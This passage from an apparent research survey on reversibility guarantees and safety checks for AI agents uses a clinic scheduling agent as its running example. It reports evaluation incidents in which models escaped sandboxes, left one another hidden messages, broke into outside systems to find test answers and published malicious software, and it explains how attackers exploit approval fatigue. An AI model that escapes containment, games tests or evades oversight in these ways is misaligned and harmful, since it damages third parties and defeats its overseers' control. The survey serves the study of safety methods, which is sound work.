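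Whether the clinic's agent can send its notices depends on the rating scheme. *Revisable by Design* would class a notice as compensable, because the agent can send a correction, and so would allow it. Kang and colleagues' system would score the notice 0 if the person writing the list counted it as an external side effect. The agent would then lose the same 30 daily excursions that a permanent flag for every irreversible disclosure would rule out.

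### Snapshots and human approval

*PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) combines snapshots with checks on each action. The language model can only propose actions, and a separate program checks each proposal and carries out those that pass. Before this program overwrites or deletes a file, or changes a setting or a database, it saves a copy of what is there. Fokou claims that, as a result, no action within the system's domain of control is truly irreversible. He concedes that emails, published messages and requests to other companies' services may be irreversible, and recommends that a person approve irreversible external actions in advance.

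Fokou tested the checks with 280 harmful actions, assuming that an attacker already controlled the language model. The default settings stopped 277. Of the three that got through, one deleted a temporary file, which a snapshot could restore, and another sent data to an outside address, which a snapshot could not undo. The default settings also let through all 50 legitimate actions, but with a sample that small, the true rate of false alarms could be as high as about 6%. Stricter settings stopped all 280 harmful actions but also blocked 18 of the 50 legitimate ones.

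If the clinic used the stricter settings and sent doubtful actions to the manager instead of blocking them, a 36% false-alarm rate would give her about 14 needless requests in a day of 40 legitimate actions. People who get many such requests may start approving them without reading them, which is called *approval fatigue*. An attacker can cause it by sending many harmless requests before the harmful one. Fokou's system therefore limits how often it asks. The tests do not show whether this limit prevents fatigue, because a script supplied the person's answers. Only four of the 12 cases written to test human approval reached that step, and the script gave the right answer each time.

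The manager may catch more errors if she has fewer notices to approve, as some invented figures show. Suppose the clinic sends 30 notices a day, or 7,500 in a working year, and 75 of them are wrong. If she has to approve all 7,500, she might skim them and catch 30% of the errors, or about 23. Now suppose she reviews only the five riskiest notices each day, and these include 60% of all errors. If she reads them properly and catches 90% of the errors among them, she catches about 41 while reviewing a sixth as many notices. At these detection rates, the short list catches more errors whenever it contains more than a third of them.

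A high approval rate could mean that the manager is fatigued or that the agent is making few mistakes. The log would record careless and careful approvals in the same way, so the clinic could occasionally insert a plainly wrong request and see whether the manager rejects it.

Requests can also go unanswered, for example when the manager is at lunch. Fokou's system refuses any request that gets no answer within a set time, 300 seconds by default. He accepts that this will sometimes block legitimate actions, because it also stops harmful ones. Refusal is usually sensible for a file deletion. But if the request is to tell a patient to stop eating before tomorrow's operation, refusing it can mean she doesn't get the operation. For messages like this, the clinic would do better to pass an unanswered request to a second member of staff.

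### Limiting the size of a mistake

Suppose the clinic's agent may cancel five appointments before it has to ask the manager. The mistake at ten o'clock affects five patients instead of 30. If one in five of them changes plans before noon, as before, one patient misses her appointment instead of six. The request to cancel a sixth appointment also alerts the manager while she still has time to contact the first five patients. But when a doctor really is ill and the agent has to cancel 12 appointments, the manager must approve the work twice.

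The limit also has to cover the whole day, because an agent that may cancel five appointments per excursion could cancel 200 in 40 excursions without breaking the rule.

The clinic can choose a different combination of safeguards for each action. It can forbid public links, because its agent rarely needs one. The agent can search for the usual length of a chemotherapy session, but a filter should remove the patient's name, age and other details first. For cancellations, the clinic could combine the limit of five with a two-hour hold for appointments on later days and a small budget for taxis.

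Limiting the number of messages an agent can send does little to prevent a harm that a single message can cause. A limit of one email a day would not protect a patient if the agent emailed her HIV diagnosis to her employer. The clinic could instead forbid the agent to put a diagnosis in any email, or require a doctor to check the address and approve each email.

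## Testing whether the guarantee can hold in open-ended settings

The clinic can forbid its agent to email a diagnosis because somebody has thought of that harm. In an open-ended setting, nobody can list the relevant objects, people and consequences in advance, so some harms will have no rule against them. Designers might hope to cover those harms by writing the return guarantee in a much richer model. They need such a model least when they can keep all the agent's effects inside a boundary.

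### Closed environments

Suppose the supplier tests the clinic's agent on an isolated machine with invented patients, a mail server that delivers nothing and no network connection. The supplier saves the machine's whole memory and disk before each run and restores them afterwards. Let $x$ be the state of everything inside the machine and $y$ the state of everything outside, so that the world state is $(x, y)$. After the restore, the world is in the state

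$$(x_0,\ y_T),$$

where $x_0$ is the saved machine and $y_T$ is the outside world at the end of the run. If nothing the agent does can influence $y$, then $y_T$ is the same as it would have been without the run, and the restore has removed every effect the agent had. The supplier did not have to describe $y$ at all. It only had to know that the boundary held.

The test results still have to cross the boundary, because the supplier's engineers read them. The engineers can treat the results with suspicion, for instance by not running any code the agent has written.

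AI companies use environments of this kind to measure how well their models can hack. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that models they were testing had got into real organisations' systems. OpenAI (2026) describes its test environment as highly isolated and says the models' only permitted outlet was a service it hosted for installing software packages. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that service and used it to reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test.

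Restoring part of the environment had already failed once. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents in training runs had been leaving one another messages in the package service since May. On 4 July their activity brought the service down, and OpenAI rebuilt it and restarted the tests. By 8 July agents had set up a new message board and were back on the internet. The rebuilt service no longer contained the old messages or the exposed credentials, but it still had flaws that let agents out, and the models were still inclined to look for them. During the break-in that followed, agents also copied some of Hugging Face's private evaluation data into a public dataset, and rebuilding OpenAI's machines could not make that data private again.

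*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes tests in which the boundary was open from the start. A misunderstanding with an outside evaluation company had left some test machines connected to the internet, although the models had been told they had no access. The models got into the systems of three organisations. In one case, a model published a malicious software package that was publicly available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. The registry's security system removed the package, but the code had already run, and the model had used login details stolen from one company to get further into that company's systems. The earliest incidents dated from April, and Anthropic found them in late July. The two organisations it had managed to contact by then had not noticed anything.

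A test of the boundary could easily have missed the problem. Anthropic found six affected runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. If such runs turned up at random, a tester watching 1,000 runs would have had only a 4% chance of seeing one. Four of the six came from a single evaluation, so a tester who skipped that evaluation would have had even less chance. The tester's time would have been better spent checking every network path before the tests began, which Anthropic lists among the measures that could have helped.

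The incidents also expose a weakness in any safeguard that relies on the agent's own estimate of reversibility. An agent that believes it is in a sealed simulation will rate every action as reversible, including publishing malicious software. The model that published the package considered whether the registry was real and noted that publishing would be wrong if it was. It concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the date on the systems was in 2026. When outside computers began to install the package, it assumed they were part of the exercise.

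A delivery robot, a scheduling agent or a shopping assistant is useful only because it affects the world outside its own machine. The designer therefore cannot seal it off from that world and has to extend the model to cover those effects.

### Larger and learned vocabularies

The planning method that Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues published in 2022 can protect only those goals of others that it can state in a fixed vocabulary of facts, so the most direct extension is to add facts. If oil from the robot truck in their example also poisoned a stream that no fact described, the method would give the same score to a plan that poisoned the stream and one that did not.

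A designer can use a language model to help think of relevant facts. If the clinic asked one what patients arrange around an appointment, the answer would probably include transport, childcare, time off work and fasting, which would have been enough to put minibus seats on the list. But the clinic's software still could not read the minibus company's bookings, so the agent would have to guess whether a given patient had a seat. A system can also learn its own features from data, but it tends to keep those that help with the task it is trained on. Features learned from scheduling records would be good for predicting which doctor is free, but might include nothing about who shares a phone.

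Past incidents give a rough estimate of how much a vocabulary still misses. In 1953 the statistician I. J. Good published a method that he credited to Alan Turing. If $N$ recorded incidents include $n_1$ types that have occurred exactly once, the probability that the next incident is of a new type is about

$$\frac{n_1}{N}.$$

Suppose a group of clinics has recorded 200 incidents, and 12 types of harm have each appeared only once. The next incident then has about a 6% chance of being a new type. This estimate covers only incidents that people notice, and it assumes that conditions stay the same, so giving the agent a new tool would make the estimate unreliable.

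For each permanent harm that the designer adds, they must also choose, as with the disclosure flag, between a guarantee that forbids too much and one that does not cover the harm.

### Learning what failure looks like

A designer may find it easier to recognise a bad outcome than to write down the facts that lead to it. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) trains a safety filter for language-model agents on outcomes. Most existing filters classify a model's output as safe or unsafe and block what looks unsafe. Blocking can be dangerous too. If an agent is steering a car towards an obstacle and the filter blocks its next command, the car keeps going.

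Their method starts with a *failure set*, $\mathcal{F}$, of world states to avoid, and a margin $\ell_{\mathcal F}(s)$ that measures how far state $s$ is from failure. The margin is negative inside the failure set. The agent sees only text, so the filter works from $z$, an encoding of the recent text and actions. The safety value of a starting point $z_0$ is

$$V(z_0) = \max_{\pi}\ \min_{t\ge 0}\ \ell_{\mathcal F}(s_t),$$

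which is the closest the system ever comes to failure if the agent does its best to stay away. If the value is negative, no policy can prevent a failure. The filter lets the agent act as long as the estimated value after the proposed action is positive, and otherwise substitutes an action from a fallback policy. "Recovery" here means steering away before a failure happens. The method does not undo a failure that has already occurred, so it suits irreversible harms better than a promise of return does.

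Pandya and colleagues built the filter, ReGuard, from a language model with about a billion parameters and trained it by trial and error in simulators. In the main test, a car had to pass obstacles without leaving the road. The table shows how often each system succeeded when it drove the car itself.

| System | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with access to the true state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
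| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Trained on a language model's verdict on each action | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, no extra training | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o, no extra training | 31.7% | 68.2% |

ReGuard performed nearly as well as the version with access to the true state, which is good evidence that text can contain enough information to avoid this kind of harm. The untrained models date from 2024 and 2025, and GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so how well a newer model would do without training remains uncertain.

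The same filter also improved the driving of three other language models without retraining. A conventional filter that stopped the car at the first sign of danger had fewer failures, but only because stopping ended the simulation before the crash. It did not increase the number of cars that reached the goal. Pairing the conventional filter with a separately trained recovery policy hardly helped, because the filter checked only whether the next action would cause a crash and so often stepped in when a crash was already inevitable.

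In a shopping test, the agent had to get a cart below 50 dollars by removing at most five items. ReGuard and GPT-4o each succeeded from seven of eight starting carts, but eight carts are too few to show much about either. ReGuard also learned to advise a simulated driver, played by another language model. Stepping in when the driver's intended action looked dangerous raised the share of safe arrivals from 44.9% to 64.2%. But the researchers supplied the correct manoeuvre, and ReGuard only had to word the advice.

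ReGuard's monitor flagged as unsafe only 56% of the actions from which its fallback policy failed to keep the car safe. It therefore overestimated ReGuard's ability to recover. This weakness matters particularly for a return guarantee, because the clinic's supplier is promising that ability.

The definition of $\mathcal{F}$ refers to true states of the world, so in principle it could include a stranger's knowledge of a patient's illness. But training requires computing the margin. Pandya and colleagues assume a simulator that reliably detects failures, and they acknowledge that many areas where agents work have no such simulator. They also train each filter for one fixed definition of safety. In the shopping test, the margin is the budget minus the total in the cart. An agent that stayed within the budget but bought a pregnancy test on an account the customer shares with her parents would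 get a perfect score.

Related filters learn to recognize failures from images. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) addresses failures that are easy to see but hard to write as a formula, such as a robot spilling the contents of a bag. The filter that Seo and Bajcsy tested on a robot serving an egg is of the same kind. With these methods, the designer doesn't have to write the formula, but someone must still label examples of the failure.

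*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a filter that also steers away from situations in which its predictions are unreliable, so it can avoid some hazards that nobody has labelled. This works when danger looks unfamiliar, but at the clinic, the harmful cancellation of 30 appointments looked just like a harmless one, and creating the public link took the same few commands as creating an ordinary one.

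### Penalties for lost options

Some researchers have tried to do without a description of harm altogether. Their idea is that most damage closes off options, so an agent that preserves options will avoid damage it has never heard of. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing Side Effects Using Stepwise Relative Reachability*, penalise an agent for making states harder to reach. With $s_t$ as the current state and $s'_t$ as a baseline for comparison, the penalty is

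$$d(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S} \max\{R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\ 0\}.$$

$R(x; s)$ measures how easily the agent can get from $x$ to $s$, on a scale from 0 (impossible) to 1 (already there). The penalty is the average loss in $R$ over all states $s$. It grows with the amount of damage, whereas a test of whether the agent can still return to a safe state has only two outcomes. In one gridworld, the shortest route pushes a box into a corner from which nobody can retrieve it. An agent with the penalty takes a slightly longer route that leaves the box movable.

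The choice of baseline mattered as much as the formula. In a simulated restaurant, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person. If the baseline is the starting state, the eaten dish counts as a lost option, and the agent has an incentive to take the sushi off the belt before the person gets it. A similar agent at the clinic might stop patients from cancelling their own appointments, because each cancellation makes the morning's calendar harder to restore.

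Comparing the outcome with what would have happened if the agent had never acted removes that incentive, but it gives the agent a new incentive to undo its own work. In a second gridworld, the agent earns a reward for saving a vase from falling off the end of a belt. After collecting the reward, it puts the vase back on the belt, because the vase would have broken if the agent had never acted. Krakovna and colleagues avoided both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment, starting from the situation the agent had already created.

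*Attainable utility preservation*, from *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2020), uses goals where relative reachability uses states. The designer gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random, and penalises any action $a$ that changes how well it could pursue them:

$$\text{Penalty}(s,a) = \sum_i \big|\,Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\,\big| .$$

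$Q_i(s,a)$ is the reward the agent could expect on goal $i$ after taking action $a$, and $\varnothing$ means doing nothing. Taking the absolute value penalises gains in ability as well as losses. In one gridworld, an agent can earn more by disabling its off-switch, and doing so increases its options. The agent left the switch alone under attainable utility preservation, but relative reachability, which counts only losses, did not prevent the agent from disabling it.

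Krakovna and colleagues returned to the sushi problem in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020). Their agent earns extra reward for remaining able to do tasks it might be assigned later. This reward alone again encourages the agent to interfere with other people, since a future task might require the sushi. They therefore count only tasks that would still have been possible under a default such as doing nothing. They prove that this removes the incentive to interfere when every action has a predictable result, and the method avoided interference in their gridworlds.

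The approach also works in larger simulations. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested attainable utility preservation in SafeLife, a game in which the agent moves among fragile patterns that grow and decay by their own rules. A single random auxiliary goal was enough for the agent to complete its tasks while avoiding many side effects. This suggests that preserving options also protects things the designer did not have in mind.

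The evidence is much weaker for harms that leave the agent's own options untouched. After a stranger copies the patient list, the clinic's agent can reach every calendar, permission and message queue that it could before, so relative reachability gives a penalty of zero. Attainable utility preservation does the same if the auxiliary goals concern the clinic's software. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues' method is based on other people's options instead, but the designer then has to model those people.

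Doing nothing is also an uncertain standard for judging side effects. If a doctor falls ill, a scheduling agent that does nothing leaves a dozen patients in the waiting room, yet by this standard it has caused no side effect.

### Choosing which differences matter

Every action leaves some trace. Even if the clinic's agent moves an appointment and moves it straight back, the processor has warmed up slightly, a log has grown by two lines and a second has passed. A guarantee that required the world to be exactly as it was would therefore forbid the agent to do anything. Even if these methods used a model that recorded everything, somebody would still have to decide which differences count as harm, because that can't be determined by measurement.

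The people affected by a leak may disagree about whether it is harmful. One patient is glad that the clinic's notice also reached her husband, while another has told her husband nothing about her illness, yet the message and what the husbands learn from it are the same. Judgments of harm can also change over time. A list of people who have had a particular treatment may be harmless when the clinic makes it and dangerous ten years later, after a change in the law. Even a designer who had recorded every physical detail of the leak would have misclassified it.

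This argument is a reason not to call the list complete, but a partial list is still useful. If the clinic's staff and patients agree on 50 kinds of harm, a guarantee that covers all 50 is worth having, and the estimate from past incidents gives some idea of what remains.

A designer could also define harm as anything an affected person would object to. This definition leaves nothing out, but the agent can't look up the answer in its model state, so it has to predict what people would object to, or ask them.

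### Environments that look the same until the act

Prediction from experience has a limit of its own. Suppose the clinic's agent has never merged two patient files. In world A, the records system keeps the originals and a merge is easy to undo. In world B, the system deletes them. The two worlds are the same in every other way. By Bayes' rule, after any history $h$ without a merge,

$$\frac{\Pr(B\mid h)}{\Pr(A\mid h)} = \frac{\Pr(B)}{\Pr(A)}\times\frac{\Pr(h\mid B)}{\Pr(h\mid A)} = \frac{\Pr(B)}{\Pr(A)},$$

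because both worlds make the history equally likely. If the agent starts with a 1% probability for world B, it still has 1% after 10,000 successful excursions. The merge itself would settle the question, but too late.

Real agents have other evidence. The records system may have a manual, just as Railway's documentation included a warning that wiping a volume would delete its backups. Other systems may also behave like the records system. But the agent can learn from this evidence only by assuming that the manual is right or that the systems are similar, and its own harmless excursions test neither assumption.

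Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove a theorem about this kind of ambiguity. They consider an agent that cannot rule out in advance any environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate. Such an agent is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if, in every one of these environments, its expected reward eventually gets arbitrarily close to the best it could achieve from its position at that time. Because the standard depends on the agent's current position, an agent trapped in a pit still counts as optimal if it does as well as it can there.

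The theorem needs one assumption about the true environment, called "No Heaven": no course of action leads to near-maximal reward forever. Under this assumption, any event is certain either to happen or to become inaccessible. The agent is therefore either destroyed or left unable to cause its own destruction. Cohen and colleagues call this inability incapacitation, since an agent that can act freely in the real world can nearly always find some way to destroy itself.

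The proof constructs a false paradise. Suppose the agent would try some risky sequence of actions only five times and then never again, although it keeps getting the chance. There is another computable environment that matches the true one exactly until the sixth try and then gives maximal reward forever. The agent never makes the sixth try, so it can't tell the two apart. In the other environment it would be missing a much larger reward at every opportunity, which contradicts the claim that it becomes optimal everywhere. It must therefore try every such sequence again and again without end. If each try has at least a probability $\varepsilon$ of causing the event, the chance that the event has not happened after $n$ separate tries is at most

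$$(1-\varepsilon)^n .$$

With $\varepsilon$ at 0.001, that is about 0.00005 after 10,000 tries.

The theorem holds for any event that appears in the agent's own history of actions, observations and rewards, so it also covers the creation of a public link. An agent that insisted on becoming optimal everywhere would eventually create one, unless links became inaccessible. The clinic would welcome losing access to links, and its manager can switch them off, but she can take such precautions only against dangers she knows about.

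The theorem does not apply to agents that are not required to become optimal in every environment, and it does not establish when the others will come to harm. Cohen and colleagues describe a Bayesian agent that chooses between a certain reward of 0.5 per step and an alternative that might at some point start to yield 1. After one late failure of the alternative, trying it again is worth less than 0.46 on average, so the agent sensibly stops exploring. A return guarantee can also stop an agent from exploring. With a safety level of 0.995, the clinic's agent is not allowed to merge files while it gives world B a 1% probability, and without outside information it will never find out whether merging is safe.

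### Asking a mentor

The agent can learn from somebody who already knows how to behave. Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which never explores on its own. When it expects to learn a lot, it is likely to hand control to a mentor and watch what the mentor does and what happens next. They prove that Mentee eventually performs at least as well as the mentor and that the probability of handing over control goes to zero. In a simple simulated environment with traps and a weak mentor, Mentee did better than both its mentor and existing asymptotically optimal agents.

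The proof assumes that the true environment and the mentor's policy are among the possibilities Mentee considers from the start, and that Mentee gives little weight to the very distant future. Mentee is also an idealised agent, because nobody could fully carry out its calculations over all computable environments. Most importantly, the designer must trust the mentor not to cause the harm in question.

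A mentor who acts can prevent harms that a supervisor who only approves actions might miss. Cohen and colleagues point out that a person may never take a complicated, dangerous series of actions, simply because it is unfamiliar, but may not recognise the danger when someone else proposes it. For example, an experienced receptionist might always phone elderly patients before moving an appointment, and so learn about the minibus, but be unable to say why an agent's plan to email them was bad.

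Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, work without a prior over possible worlds. Their agent receives an input at each step and either acts or asks the mentor, who shows it what to do. They define a catastrophe as any irreparable harm, and let $\mu_t(x_t, y_t)$ be the probability of avoiding one at step $t$ when the agent takes action $y_t$ on input $x_t$. The agent never observes this probability. Its *regret* is the amount by which the mentor's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe exceeds its own:

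$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t\big(x_t,\pi^m(x_t)\big)\ -\ \prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,y_t),$$

where $\pi^m$ is the mentor's policy. The aim is for this total to approach zero as $T$ grows while the agent asks less and less often. Ordinary learning theory requires only that the *average* regret per step approach zero, which is far too lenient here. If the extra risk per step is $1/\sqrt{T}$, it shrinks as the run gets longer, but over 10,000 steps it is 1% each time and the agent almost certainly causes a catastrophe.

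To learn from an answer, the agent must be able to apply it elsewhere. Plaut and colleagues assume *local generalization*: if two inputs are similar, the mentor's action for one is almost as safe for the other. Formally, for some constant $L$,

$$\big|\mu_t\big(x,\pi^m(x)\big)-\mu_t\big(x,\pi^m(x')\big)\big|\ \le\ L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert .$$

If $L$ is 0.1 and the inputs are 0.05 apart, borrowing the answer adds at most half a percentage point to the risk.

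That assumption alone is not enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that in the worst case, any agent that comes to ask its mentor only rarely is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor could certainly avoid one. This is because a mentor whose behavior is unrestricted may follow a different rule in each of many dissimilar situations, so the agent would have to ask about nearly all of them.

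The positive result also assumes that the agent knows a class of policies that includes the mentor's, and that this class is simple enough to learn in the ordinary setting, where mistakes are never catastrophic. In one version, even an opponent who chooses the inputs can force only a limited number of mistakes on a good learner. In another, the class can be richer, but the opponent cannot concentrate the inputs too heavily on a few hard cases. Under either condition, Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm whose total regret and rate of asking the mentor for help both approach zero. The algorithm does not need to know $L$ or start with a list of dangerous actions.

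*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) extends this approach to agents that must also earn a high reward in environments where some actions can't be undone. Kosoy (2019) had already proved a reward guarantee for a different kind of agent, which takes an action in a state only after seeing the mentor take it there. Kosoy's rule is safe if the mentor is, but exactly the same state seldom occurs twice in an open-ended setting, so an agent there has to judge which situations are similar.

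At the clinic, that judgement can easily go wrong. Moving an appointment by two days is usually harmless for a routine check-up but can kill a dialysis patient. If the agent compares bookings by doctor, length and time of day, the two appointments can look almost identical, and local generalization fails. Plaut and colleagues need only some way of describing situations that puts such cases far apart, which is much less than a complete list of harms. Still, somebody has to make sure the agent's inputs include the type of treatment.

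The guarantee also compares the agent with the mentor, so a harm the mentor would also have caused adds nothing to the regret. If the practice manager has never heard of the minibus, an agent that learns from her will cancel appointments as she would and have no regret.

A mentor can also share the agent's false beliefs about the boundary. In Anthropic's tests, neither the company nor its partner knew that the machines were online, so a model that asked whether it was in a simulation would have got the wrong answer. Asking permission for specific actions might have worked better. Before it could publish its package, the model had to register a real email account, and it looked for ways to pay for a phone number. If it had asked someone for permission to do either, that person would have had good reason to check the network connection.
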